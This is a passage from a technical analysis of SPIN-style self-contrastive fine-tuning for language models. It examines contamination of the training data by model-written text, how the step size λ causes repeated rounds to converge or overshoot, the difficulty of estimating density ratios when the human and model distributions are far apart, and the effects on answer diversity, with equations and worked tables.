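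The closest relative of SPIN in this field is Direct Discriminative Optimization. Alemohammad and colleagues describe it as using the log-likelihood ratio of two models as a built-in classifier, and report that it strongly improves both diffusion and token-based image models. These results are all for images, where the main measure penalises loss of variety. Most language model benchmarks don't, so similar gains in text could be harder to detect.

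### When the human answers include model text

The human answers considered so far were all written by people, but this is becoming difficult to guarantee. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SynthSentry* that any large collection of web text now contains an unknown amount of machine writing. If self-contrastive training used such text as its human examples, the model would learn to imitate some machine writing, and the research on collapse would apply more directly.

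Consider first a share c of text from the current model. This could happen if developers collect new reference answers between rounds from people who use the model to write them. The reference answers then have the distribution

(1 − c) p_data + c p_t

With λ = 1 and exact fitting, this mixture is the next model. Subtracting p_data from both sides gives

p_(t+1) − p_data = c (p_t − p_data)

The model's own text slows training, but p_data is still the only fixed point as long as the contamination rate c is below 1. Each round multiplies the error by c, so at 30% contamination, 30% of the original error is left after one round, 9% after two and about 3% after three.

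Contamination also makes the human signal harder to detect. When both answers in a pair come from the current model, the pair adds noise but on average no information about people. If a fraction c of the pairs are like this and the model is already close to the human distribution, the signal is multiplied by 1 − c while the noise stays about the same. Training then needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many pairs, which is four times as many when half are contaminated.

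Text from a fixed older model is worse. If a share c of the reference answers comes from an older model with distribution q, the target in every round is (1 − c) p_data + c q, and further rounds can't remove the older model's contribution. Suppose people choose A half the time, the older model chooses it 99% of the time, and 20% of the reference answers come from the older model. Training then leads to about 60% A. Wang, Niu and Li prove the equivalent result for imitation, where a fixed bias in the real data sets the limit of training. In the main SPIN experiment, ChatGPT wrote all the reference answers, so c was 1.

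This distinction may help explain some of the more alarming results. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. If that data has a fixed bias, the model can improve only until its other errors are smaller than the bias. A tiny share of bad data can then stop further improvement while doing little absolute harm.

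The two kinds of contamination can also combine. If a share b of the references comes from an old model and a share c from the current one, the old model makes up b/(1 − c) of the distribution at the fixed point. For example, if b is 10% and c is 50%, the old model makes up 20% of the final distribution. The current model's text adds no bias when the model is at p_data, but it repeats any bias the model already has.

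Real training also adds its own error in each round through limited data, imperfect optimisation and truncated sampling. Let d_t be the distance from p_data after t rounds, and suppose each round adds an error of at most δ. With contamination from the current model only,

d_(t+1) ≤ c · d_t + δ

Repeating this gives δ(1 + c + c² + …) plus a remainder that vanishes, so in the long run the distance is at most δ/(1 − c).

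| Share of current-model text | Original error left after five rounds | Long-run limit from new errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.001% | 1.1 δ |
| 50% | 3% | 2 δ |
| 90% | 59% | 10 δ |
| 100% | 100% | none |

The last row corresponds to the original collapse experiments, where nothing corrects the model's drift. The second paper by Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan contains a bound of the same form for diffusion models. These bounds are worst cases because they assume that all the errors point in the same direction. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the typical distance at 90% contamination is about 2.3 δ instead of 10 δ.

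Developers can try to remove model-written text before training. Myakala and colleagues built a screening tool for this that checks for reduced vocabulary, missing rare phrases and unusually close agreement among several language models about how predictable a text is. In their small fine-tuning test, contamination caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and removing more text than was contaminated risked doing harm. For self-contrastive training, it would help more to know which model wrote the text, because the current model's answers mostly slow training, while an older model's answers change where it ends up.

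## Step size: do repeated rounds approach the target or overshoot it?

With λ = 1, an exact round of SPIN takes the model straight to the human distribution, p_data. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for their first three rounds and 5.0 for the fourth. At 0.1, an exact round would far overshoot p_data, and the next would overshoot it even further in the opposite direction. Yet their average score rose in every round, so their training can't have followed the exact update.

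### How λ sets the step

The exact update multiplies p_t by (p_data/p_t)^(1/λ) and rescales the result. Taking logs and subtracting log p_data from both sides gives

log [p_(t+1)(y|x) / p_data(y|x)] = (1 − 1/λ) · log [p_t(y|x) / p_data(y|x)] + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out when we compare two answers. We define the model's error on an answer as the log ratio of model to human probability. Each round multiplies the difference between any two answers' errors by 1 − 1/λ. The differences shrink to zero if λ is above 1/2, because the multiplier then lies between −1 and 1.

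Suppose people give answer A 60% of the time and the model gives it 80% of the time, with B as the only alternative. In log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], people are at 0.41 and the model is at 1.39, an error of 0.98. At λ = 1/2, each round multiplies the error by −1, so the first round takes the model to 0.41 − 0.98 = −0.57, or 36%, and the second takes it back to 80%.

| λ | Multiplier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
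| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.8 | 76.7% | 73.8% | 71.3% | Approaches 60% from above |
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | Stays at 60% |
| 2/3 | −0.5 | 47.9% | 65.7% | 57.0% | Approaches 60% from alternating sides |
| 1/2 | −1 | 36% | 80% | 36% | Oscillates for ever |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 25.6% | 93.2% | 5.2% | Diverges |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.02% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Diverges |

Long answers make overshoot much worse because the errors on each token multiply. If the model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 1% higher than it has in human text, the whole answer is about seven times too likely. One exact round at λ = 0.1 would then make it about 60 million times too unlikely, compared with an answer whose probability was already right.

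Chen and colleagues infer convergence from the direction of the update, but a step in the right direction can still overshoot the target. They do note that a smaller λ changes the model more, and they recommend raising λ as the model nears p_data.

Li and colleagues give a convergence rate for exact updates with λ of at least 1:

KL(p_data ‖ p_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − 1/λ) · KL(p_data ‖ p_t)

In the example, a round at λ = 5 lowers the divergence by 34%, from 0.105 to 0.069 nats, while the bound guarantees only 20%. The proof requires z^(1/λ) to be concave, which holds only when λ is at least 1. For λ between 1/2 and 1, convergence follows from the multiplier instead, at least when the number of possible answers is finite. Li and colleagues also say that SPIN itself contracts toward the target, but neither the concavity proof nor the multiplier argument covers λ = 0.1.

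Their other guarantee is for the average of all the models under a linear loss, with λ proportional to the square root of the planned number of rounds, so a longer run takes smaller steps. Chen and colleagues kept λ fixed until the last round.

### The settings behind SPIN's results

Chen and colleagues took the 0.1 from the Alignment Handbook, a public code library. The library also supports DPO, which normally trains once against a fixed reference model, so an overshoot can't grow over later rounds. A small λ still has a use in SPIN because it keeps easily separated pairs from dropping out of training almost immediately.

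| Round | λ | Exact multiplier | Peak learning rate | Pairs | Steps | Most a parameter could move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | −9 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1,560 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −9 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 | 3,130 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −9 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 | 3,130 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 | 3,130 | 0.0003 |

The last column is the learning rate times the number of steps. It is a rough limit on how far each parameter can move, because RMSProp moves a parameter by about the learning rate per step when the gradient keeps the same sign.

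If every round had been exact and used only the latest opponent, the first three rounds would have multiplied the error by −729, and the fourth would have removed only a fifth of the result. Raising λ at the end can stabilise a model that is already close to its target, but it can't bring a model that has diverged back to the target.

### Stopping before the minimum

On a log scale, the exact update moves the model 1/λ times the distance to p_data. If the model follows a straight path to the exact minimum, it therefore reaches p_data after covering a fraction λ of the path. A round that covers a share s of the path multiplies the log-scale gap to p_data by 1 − s/λ, whereas a full round multiplies it by 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 0.1, a round that stops a tenth of the way reaches the human distribution, and one that stops before a fifth of the way ends closer to it than it began.

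The loss keeps falling after the model passes the target, so it can't be used to detect overshoot. In the example, at λ = 0.1, the average loss starts at 0.693 and is 0.684 when the model outputs A 60% of the time, as people do. It reaches its exact minimum, 0.646, when the model outputs A 0.02% of the time. About four-fifths of the possible improvement in the loss comes after the model passes the human distribution.

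So SPIN at this λ depends on not fully minimising its loss. It stops short partly because it trains for only two passes over the data at a tiny learning rate. RMSProp largely cancels the factor of λ in the gradient, so the learning rate and the number of steps probably limited the update in the first three rounds more than λ did.

With more than two answers, however, the path to the target may not be straight, so there may be no single stopping point that is right for all of them. The probabilities of some answers can overshoot while others have barely moved.

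With finite data, a model can bring its training loss close to zero at any λ by memorising which answer in each pair is the reference one. Something like this seems to have happened when Li and colleagues ran SPIN, because the size of the gradient fell from about 10⁴ to 10⁻⁴ during training. If the gradients of the log-probabilities stayed about as large, the weights on the pairs must have fallen by a similar factor. That would require score differences of around 18, which would mean the model had separated the training pairs almost completely.

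Average scores still rose slightly between the first and third rounds on all three models. The four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which normally compare the model's probabilities for a few supplied options, so the scores are weak evidence about the distribution of the answers it writes.

Similarly, when Chen and colleagues trained for extra passes on the first round's pairs, scores levelled off but did not fall. The extra passes should have done visible harm if stopping after two were the only safeguard. More likely, training limits itself because the gradients shrink once the model has separated most pairs, so the model nearly stops changing. This protects it from the very large steps of the exact update but doesn't make it stop at p_data.

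The sample answers that Chen and colleagues published contain a hint of overshoot. These are the word counts for their three example prompts, about commuting in Southampton, two addresses in Bonn and the economy of Horsham:

| Prompt | Reference | Starting model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Southampton | 32 | 24 | 68 | – | – |
| Bonn | 45 | 16 | 69 | 62 | 51 |
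| Horsham | 47 | 63 | 105 | 78 | 75 |

On the first two prompts, the starting model wrote less than the reference, and the first round made it write far more. On the third, it already wrote more than the reference and then wrote even more. That could be a side effect of a general push toward longer answers, though it isn't overshoot for that prompt. Later rounds brought the length back down, and Chen and colleagues say that answers typically became more concise after the first round. Three selected examples can't establish a pattern, but it would be easy to test for one by comparing average lengths over all 50,000 prompts.

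### Mixtures of earlier opponents

From the second round on, SPIN's opponent is an even mixture m of the last two models, a feature of the official code that, as *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* points out, is missing from the published algorithm. The exact update becomes

p_(t+1)(y|x) ∝ p_t(y|x) · [ p_data(y|x) / m(y|x) ]^(1/λ)

At λ = 0.1, successive models err in opposite directions, so their errors partly cancel in the mixture and the next correction is smaller. In the 60-to-80 example:

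| Opponent | λ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest model | 0.1 | 0.02% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| Even mixture of last two | 0.1 | 0.02% | 42% | Almost 100% |
| Latest model | 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Even mixture of last two | 1 | 60% | 49% | 55% |

Mixing helps for one round at λ = 0.1 but does not prevent divergence. At λ = 1 it hurts, because a model that has already reached 60% has to train against its predecessor's errors.

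For small errors, the log-odds of the mixture are close to the average of the two models' log-odds, which gives a simple rule:

e_(t+1) = e_t − (e_t + e_(t−1)) / (2λ)

Here e_t is the error after t rounds. The errors still shrink only if λ is above 1/2, so mixing does not widen the stable range. Below that range, mixing slows the error's growth. At λ = 0.1, the error eventually grows by a factor of about 2.2 per round instead of 9.

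Fictitious play, which mixes all past models equally, damps the update further because each new model makes up a smaller share of the opponent. After three rounds at λ = 0.1, a very small error would grow to 729 times its original size if the opponent is only the latest model, 79 times if it mixes the last two, and 46 times if it mixes all of them. Fictitious play eventually stops this growth even at λ = 0.1, but the error then declines very slowly.

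The experiments in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* isolate the effect of mixing fairly well. They train Google's gemma-2b on UltraChat with LoRA for four passes per round, using 50,000 pairs in the first round and 100,000 in each later one. The runs below differ only in whether the generated answers come from one previous model or two:

| | Average of six, one model | Average of six, two models | GSM8K, one model | GSM8K, two models |
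| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | 46.63 | 46.65 | 18.20 | 19.33 |
| Round 2 | 46.57 | 47.19 | 17.66 | 20.39 |
| Round 3 | 46.69 | 47.60 | 18.12 | 21.23 |

In the first round there is only one earlier model, so both runs follow the same procedure and their 1.1-point difference on GSM8K must come from chance. That makes the final 3.1-point difference suggestive but not conclusive. The run with a single opponent stays flat instead of oscillating, which is another sign that real rounds are far from exact.

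Both runs also include a second change, which the paper calls α-SPIN. It replaces the latest model in the loss with a log-scale blend of that model and the base model, with weight α on the latest model. The paper uses α = 0.95 because models stayed too close to the base model when α was below 0.8.

Under the exact update, keeping a model near its starting point does not reduce overshoot. With the latest model as the opponent, the multiplier becomes α − 1/λ, which at λ = 0.1 is −9.05, slightly worse than before. The pull toward the base model also never ends, so it moves the fixed point away from p_data. At that fixed point, the model keeps a share (1 − α)/(1 − α + 1/λ) of the base model's error, which is about 5% at λ = 1 and 20% at λ = 5. The paper reports that α-SPIN scored higher than SPIN on humanities and science questions, so the pull may help for some other reason, such as preserving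 knowledge.

The paper also tries drawing the opponent's answers from the same blend that appears in the loss. Multiplying two language models' probabilities token by token does not give the right probabilities for whole answers, so the paper trains a separate sampler. Performance then gets worse from the second round on.

### Other ways to limit the step

The simplest remedy is to remove λ from the score, as in SPACE and in IRIS, the SPIN variant by Liao and colleagues. An exact round of either method has a multiplier of zero.

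IRIS has a different adjustable number, its order, which controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. Liao and colleagues lower it from 3.0 in the first round to 0.7 in the fifth. They prove that the exact minimum is p_data at any order, so the schedule doesn't change the length of an exact step. Training in practice is incomplete, and the schedule affects only how it behaves on the way to that minimum.

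Even so, the order appears to matter. With the order fixed at 2.0, the average score on ten benchmarks peaked at 42.86 in the third round and fell to 42.18 by the fifth. With it fixed at 0.5, the score rose in every round but only reached 41.67. The score reached 43.92 with a schedule fixed in advance and 44.57 with the adaptive schedule.

The adaptive rule is unclear, however. As written, it sets the order to 1 plus half the difference between the average scores of human and generated answers at the start of the round. The model and its opponent are identical then, so every score is zero and the order should always be 1. The reported values must come from another measurement, perhaps one taken later in training.

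Li and colleagues instead limit the scores with a method called SPIF. It trains the scores of human answers toward a fixed positive value and those of generated answers toward a fixed negative value, which caps how far an exact round can push any answer. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, SPIF still peaked in the third round, at 42.40, and slipped to 41.91 by the fifth, so limiting the step evidently doesn't prevent every late decline.

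Overshoot may also explain some of SPIN's unstable reruns. If one round passes the target, the next should move back towards it, so scores that depend on the overshooting behaviour might alternately rise and fall. But when Liao and colleagues ran SPIN from zephyr-7b-sft-full, its GSM8K scores rose once and then fell, without alternating (30.25, 32.68, 36.85, 33.54 and 31.63). In *FormulaSPIN*, the share of generated training formulas that exactly match the reference rose steadily from 71.4% to 76.1%, although filtering removed some of the worst candidates before the count.

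## Missing answers and wide gaps: can the density ratio be estimated?

The exact update multiplies the opponent's probabilities by a power of the density ratio p_data/p_t, which training has to estimate from samples. The estimate is poor where the human and model distributions barely overlap.

### Answers that only one side gives

If the model gives an answer that people never give, the density ratio is zero and one exact round removes the answer for any λ. Real training also removes it fairly well, because the opponent keeps producing the answer and each appearance lowers its probability.

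An answer that people give but the model never does is harder to handle, because the ratio of human to model probability is infinite. The new model's probabilities are proportional to p_t(y|x) · exp[f(x, y)/λ], so if p_t(y|x) is zero, the answer's new probability is also zero for any finite score f.

Language models compute next-token probabilities with a softmax, whose outputs are always positive, so they never give an answer a probability of exactly zero. In principle, one exact round at λ = 1 can therefore recover any human answer. But sampling never reaches most strings, which causes a different problem.

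Suppose that on 50,000 similar prompts people choose A or B equally often, while the opponent gives B a probability of 10⁻¹² and so writes A every time. In half of the pairs both answers are A, which has no effect on the SPIN loss. In the other half, the human answer is B and the opponent's is A. With unlimited data and λ = 1, extremely rare pairs with a human A and an opponent B would keep the model's probability of B at 50%. None of these occurs in the 50,000 pairs, so the loss keeps falling until the model always writes B.

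At λ = 1, training would stall long before that. The weight w of each informative pair starts at ½ and falls to 1% by the time B's probability has grown about a hundredfold, to only 10⁻¹⁰. At λ = 0.1, the weight is still 6% when B's probability reaches 50%, so training pushes the model past the human distribution.

*SPACE* scores answers separately, which puts the minimum in the right place. A makes up half of the human answers and all of the opponent's, so the opponent writes A twice as often as it should. At the minimum, A therefore has a probability of one half, and B gets the other half because probabilities add up to one, even though the opponent never wrote B. But the slope toward this minimum is extremely shallow. At its weakest point, *SPACE*'s gradient for the log-odds of B is about 7 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.5 for SFT.

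### The density chasm

Estimates can also fail when the distributions overlap. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, describe a "density chasm", a gap so wide that a classifier can label almost every sample correctly even though its estimate of the ratio is poor. In their experiments, classifiers typically estimated the ratio well when the KL divergence was below about 20 nats and often very badly when it was larger.

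The simplest example from Rhodes and colleagues uses two one-dimensional normal distributions, with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth. The classifier has the correct form and only one unknown parameter, so they could find the minimum of the loss by trying a grid of values. With 10,000 samples, that minimum was still far from the parameter's true value.

If both distributions are centred on zero, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of 10,000 samples from the broad distribution lands within three standard deviations of the narrow one's centre. The nearest broad sample is typically about 0.0001 from zero, and almost all the narrow samples are within 0.000004 of it. A boundary anywhere between those distances separates the two sets perfectly, so the samples barely constrain the parameter. The KL divergence of the narrow distribution from the broad one is only 13.3 nats, so the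 20-nat rule of thumb is not a safe limit.

More data helps very slowly. Rhodes and colleagues found that the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, without assumptions about the distributions, N samples can't guarantee that a KL divergence is larger than log N, which is 10.8 nats for 50,000 samples.

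The proof assumes that we know p exactly and have N samples from q. It then replaces q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. At least a quarter of the time, N samples from the mixture include none from p, so they look like samples from q. But the divergence of p from the mixture is at most log N, because the mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that p gives it. A method that confidently reported a value above log N for q would therefore be wrong too often on the mixture.

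*Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2024) proves that, for a class of smooth estimators on continuous data, the root-mean-square error of the estimated ratio grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Experiments in five dimensions, with divergences from 1 to 14 nats, showed the same steep rise.

Language models have an advantage here, because we can compute their probabilities as well as sample from them. For any model p_θ,

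KL(p_data ‖ p_t) ≥ E_data[ log p_θ(y|x) − log p_t(y|x) ]

The right side equals KL(p_data ‖ p_t) − KL(p_data ‖ p_θ), and the second divergence can't be negative. So if unseen human answers are on average 30 nats more likely under a newly trained model than under the opponent, the gap was at least about 30 nats. McAllester and Stratos likewise recommend estimates based on cross-entropy, since their limit doesn't apply to them. SFT minimises cross-entropy directly, with no classifier, so the density chasm doesn't affect it, which is a good reason to prefer SFT while the gap is wide.

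### How wide the gap is for text

The divergence between two distributions over whole answers is the sum of the average divergences at each token, given the human text so far. A model that is off by 0.1 nats per token has a perplexity only about 10% higher than a perfect model's. Over 300 tokens, however, the error adds up to 30 nats, so a typical human answer is about ten trillion times as likely under p_data as under the model.

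At this rate, a 40-token answer has a gap of 4 nats, and a 2,000-token answer has a gap of 200 nats. The longer answer is close to the maximum length that Chen and colleagues allowed. The gap is probably small enough to avoid the chasm for the short Southampton answer, but almost certainly too large for a long essay. The true rate for their model is unknown, but the inequality above would give a lower bound.

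*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) suggests checking for too little overlap by plotting the estimated log ratios for samples from each distribution. After a round of SPIN, one could plot histograms of log(p_θ/p_t) for human and generated answers to new prompts. If the histograms hardly overlap, the classifier has separated the answers, but its ratios aren't reliable.

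### A loss with almost no slope

Rhodes and colleagues attribute the difficulty to finite samples. Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) show in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* that a second difficulty would remain even with unlimited data.

They study two normal distributions with variance 1 and means a distance R apart, so the KL divergence is R²/2. The loss is log 2 when the model equals the noise distribution, and its minimum is roughly exp(−R²/8), or about 0.0006 when the KL divergence is 30 nats. The loss is extremely flat around the minimum, and its curvature there shrinks at the same exponential rate as R grows.

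Gradient descent needs a step size small enough for the steepest part of the loss, which is near the start. At that step size, it takes exponentially many steps to cross the flat part. Newton's method, which rescales each step by the curvature, has the same problem, because its standard step size depends on the ratio of the smallest curvature to the largest, which is exponentially small.

Liu and colleagues propose two changes. The first is normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so that every step covers the same distance however flat the loss is. The second is to replace the logistic loss with an exponential one. For exponential families, which include the normal distribution and many other standard ones, they prove that the two changes together reduce the number of steps from exponential to polynomial in the distance between the parameters. Normalisation alone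 is enough for the one-dimensional normal example. In their experiments, normalisation also sped up training on images of handwritten digits with either loss.

SPIN already has something close to the first remedy, because RMSProp keeps its steps about the same size as gradients shrink, until the gradients are so tiny that the small constant added to the divisor makes the steps shrink too. But rescaling a gradient adds no information. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen, 2023) explains that the logistic gradient weights each example by how badly the classifier does on it, so perfectly classified examples contribute nothing. If only one pair in a batch of 64 still has much weight, RMSProp takes a full-sized step based almost entirely on that pair.

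The exponential loss would be riskier for SPIN. Theorem 5.2 covers it, and its exact step is half as long as the logistic loss's, so a single round would recover p_data at λ = ½. But a pair whose scores are in the wrong order by 10 would get a weight of about 22,000, so a few odd pairs could dominate training. The logistic loss never gives a pair a weight above 1. Liu and colleagues also warn that their loss can be numerically unstable when the distributions are far apart.

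### Crossing the gap in steps

Telescoping, the remedy that Rhodes and colleagues propose, splits one hard comparison into several easier ones. It creates intermediate distributions p₁, p₂ and so on between the two ends, trains a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and adds up the estimated log ratios:

log(p₀/p_m) = log(p₀/p₁) + log(p₁/p₂) + … + log(p_(m−1)/p_m)

In the one-dimensional example, telescoping with 100 samples gave a better estimate than a single classifier with 100,000. Telescoping was also accurate in 320 dimensions with a gap of 80 nats between the distributions, while single classifiers failed above 20 nats.

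Each classifier, however, trains on samples from two neighbouring distributions, while the sum of their estimates must be accurate on samples from the two end distributions. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, placed three intermediate distributions between two narrow, well-separated normal distributions. All four classifiers were accurate on samples like their training data but inaccurate on samples from the two ends.

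Their alternative is a multinomial classifier, trained to tell all the distributions apart at once. It gives each distribution i an output h_i(x), and the log ratio of any two is the difference between their outputs, h_i(x) − h_j(x). Because it trains on samples from all the distributions, it learns about each ratio across the whole range. It still needs intermediate distributions that overlap with the distributions at both ends.

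Neither method eliminates the problems the gap causes. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) argues that intermediate distributions help during training but don't remove the effect of the gap when the estimate is used. The paper studies the average log ratio of two known distributions over samples from a third, and proves a lower limit on the width of any guaranteed interval for that average. The limit falls by only 2 log N with N samples, so a thousand times as much data reduces it by about 14 nats. Newer methods often replace the chain with a continuous path. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) does this and tests its estimator on normal distributions that are far apart.

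For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues create intermediate samples by swapping parts of one sample for parts of another. Text spliced this way would be incoherent, but the model could instead create intermediate samples by continuing the opening of a human answer. In our example, moving the switch from human to model text one token later changes the distribution by 0.1 nats, and moving it 30 tokens later changes it by 3 nats. If the switch moves one token at a time, this method comes close to SFT, which trains the model on every token given the human text before it.

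SPIN's rounds aren't the intermediate steps of a telescoping estimator, because each round compares the opponent with p_data itself, not with a nearby distribution. The first round therefore has to estimate the density ratio across the whole gap. Raising λ doesn't narrow the gap, since the best score is log(p_data/p_t) for every λ. The gap narrows only if training on a poor estimate still moves the model toward p_data.

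In the A-or-B example at λ = 1, suppose each round stops when the pairs' weight has dropped to 1%. Each new opponent resets the weights to ½, so B becomes about a hundred times as likely per round. After five rounds B has a probability of about 1%, and the opponent writes it often enough for pairs of the opposite kind to appear. An exact sixth round reaches 50%. Later rounds can also correct earlier mistakes, whereas errors in a telescoped chain stay in the sum. The comparison also becomes more informative as the opponent improves. Chehab and colleagues prove that the best noise distribution isn't exactly the data distribution, but they find that the gain from using it instead can be modest.

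The starting point therefore matters a lot. The chasm could plausibly explain SPACE's early lead over SPIN when Wang and colleagues started from an untuned base model, whose answers were probably very easy to recognise. SPIN can separate a human answer from a generated one just by making the generated answer less likely, and the pair then loses its weight even if the human answer has become no more likely. SPACE would keep training on the human answer. The chasm is also a reason to start with SFT, as Chen and colleagues did.

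### One human answer per prompt

With only one human answer and one generated answer per prompt, a flexible model can memorise which is which. The loss then approaches zero as the score differences grow, but stays above zero for any finite scores. Kitazawa illustrates the same problem with samples at 1, 2, …, R from one distribution and R + 1, R + 2, … from the other. Because the two sets share no values, a flexible estimator can push the ratios toward zero on one set and infinity on the other.

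Because a probability can't exceed one, the human answer's score can't exceed −λ log p_t(y|x). Continued training can therefore bring the loss towards zero only by driving the probability of the generated answer towards zero. The human answer has to keep some probability, or at least lose it more slowly than the generated answer, but the loss doesn't determine where the rest goes. If the opponent supplied unlimited answers to each prompt, training would lower the probability of every answer except the human one. The target for each prompt would then be that single memorised answer, which is also the target of SFT on the same data.

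Both methods depend on the model generalising across prompts, because neither can recover the human distribution from one prompt alone. Suppose people begin 30% of their answers to questions about current statistics with a disclaimer, and the opponent does so 10% of the time. If one parameter controls the disclaimer rate for all such questions, an exact round at λ = 1 sets that rate to 30%.

If every prompt has its own parameter, the same data give a different result. On 27% of prompts, only the human answer has a disclaimer, so the model learns to always include one. On 7%, only the generated answer has one, so the model learns to never include it. On the other 66%, the answers agree and the rate stays at 10%. The overall rate on the training prompts is about 34%, close to the human rate, but the rate is wrong on every prompt and the model has learned nothing about new ones. Real networks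 are somewhere between these two cases.

The usual safeguard is to stop training when the loss on unseen pairs stops falling. At λ = 1 this works as intended, because the loss with unlimited data is lowest at p_data. At λ = 0.1 the minimum lies beyond p_data, so early stopping can guard against memorisation but not against overshooting p_data.

### The conflict over λ

On long answers, λ also determines how far training gets before the pairs lose their weight. Let J be the sum of the two divergences, KL(p_data ‖ p_t) + KL(p_t ‖ p_data). When the model reaches p_data, the average difference in scores is λJ. If it has covered a fraction s of the way on a log scale, the average difference is λsJ. A pair's weight is down to 1% when the difference reaches log 99, or about 4.6, so a typical pair has almost dropped out at

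s = 4.6 / (λJ)

With 0.1 nats per token in each direction, J is 0.2 times the number of tokens. The table gives the share of the gap that training has covered when a typical pair's weight reaches 1%. At 100% the model matches p_data, and above 200% it is further from p_data than when it started.

| Length of answer | J | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 tokens | 6 nats | 77% | 770% |
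| 100 tokens | 20 nats | 23% | 230% |
| 300 tokens | 60 nats | 8% | 77% |
| 1,000 tokens | 200 nats | 2% | 23% |

At λ = 1, training on 300-token answers nearly stops after covering 8% of the gap. At λ = 0.1 it covers most of the gap, which may be why this value works reasonably well in practice even though its exact update diverges. But λ = 0.1 also allows a large overshoot on short answers and leaves very long ones far from the target. Exact rounds converge only if λ is above ½, and a typical pair keeps at least 1% of its weight all the way to p_data only if λ is below 4.6/J. A single λ can meet both conditions only when J is less than about 9 nats, or 46 tokens at this rate.

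The 1% cutoff is arbitrary, but a cutoff of 0.1% would extend the distances by only half. Unusual pairs keep their weight for longer than typical ones, but they make little difference at λ = 1. If the log ratios are roughly normal, only about one pair in 50 million would still be scored in the wrong order once the model had closed a 60-nat gap.

Chen and colleagues advise raising λ as the model approaches p_data, which is consistent with this because J shrinks along the way. Another option is to keep λ at 1 and replace the opponent more often. If each round stops at the 1% point and the differences are spread evenly over many tokens, J falls by about 9 nats per round, from 60 to about 2 after seven rounds, and the model does not pass the target. Real classifiers may first learn one obvious feature, such as a disclaimer, so progress could be much less even.

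Replacing the generated answers frequently is practical. Chen and colleagues took 1.45 hours to generate 50,000 answers, compared with 4.32 hours for the first round of training, so generating seven sets would take about ten hours on the same machine. Fresher answers raised the score in the preference test in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, which is some evidence that frequent replacement also helps.

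## Diversity: does the contrast narrow or widen what the model says?

Most rounds stop before the model matches the human distribution, and its answers can then vary either more or less than people's. The outcome depends on the model's capacity, its starting point, the scale λ and the weight the loss gives the model's own answers.

### Covering every answer or settling on a few

Suppose half of people answer a question briefly, in about 40 words, and half at length, in about 100, with a standard deviation of 10 words within each group. Suppose also that the model can represent only a single bell-shaped distribution of lengths.

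Likelihood training minimises KL(p_data ‖ p_θ). The best fit matches the mean (70 words) and standard deviation (about 32) of all the human answers together. About a quarter of the model's answers are then between 60 and 80 words long, compared with 2% of the human ones. A model that wrote only the long answers would not produce too many answers of this length, but its divergence would be 8.3 nats instead of 0.46, because it gives the short answers almost no probability.

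The reverse divergence, KL(p_θ ‖ p_data), is lower for the narrow model, at 0.69 nats versus 0.94. It averages over the model's own answers, so human answers that the model never writes don't enter the average. The narrow model's divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, because it writes long answers twice as often as people do. Researchers call the forward divergence mode-covering and the reverse one mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution. A model flexible enough to match p_data would bring both divergences to zero.

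Contrastive training doesn't necessarily make the model's answers less diverse. If the opponent is already the best likelihood fit, the log-likelihood gradient averages to zero over both the human answers and the opponent's own answers. The first contrastive step is therefore zero on average and leaves the model's diversity unchanged.

### Overshoot in both directions

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. The collision ratio is the model's chance divided by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people repeat each other, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than they do.

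At λ = 1/2, where exact rounds oscillate, the update is p_data²/p_t, rescaled to add up to one. Here is one round from each of two starting models:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Collision ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1 |
| Flatter model | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Flatter model after one round | 60% | 25% | 15% | 1.17 |
| Sharper model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.42 |
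| Sharper model after one round | 30% | 37% | 33% | 0.89 |

The model that started flatter than the human distribution becomes sharper than it, and the model that started sharper becomes flatter. The second model also no longer ranks answers as people do, since the most popular human answer is now its least likely. Another exact round would return each model to its starting point, so we can learn little about the method from a single measurement after training.

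Variety can also change without any overshoot. In the earlier example at λ = 2, the model had swapped the human probabilities of two answers, 10% and 60%. The human and swapped distributions are equally varied, but a model halfway between them is more varied, with a collision ratio of 0.73.

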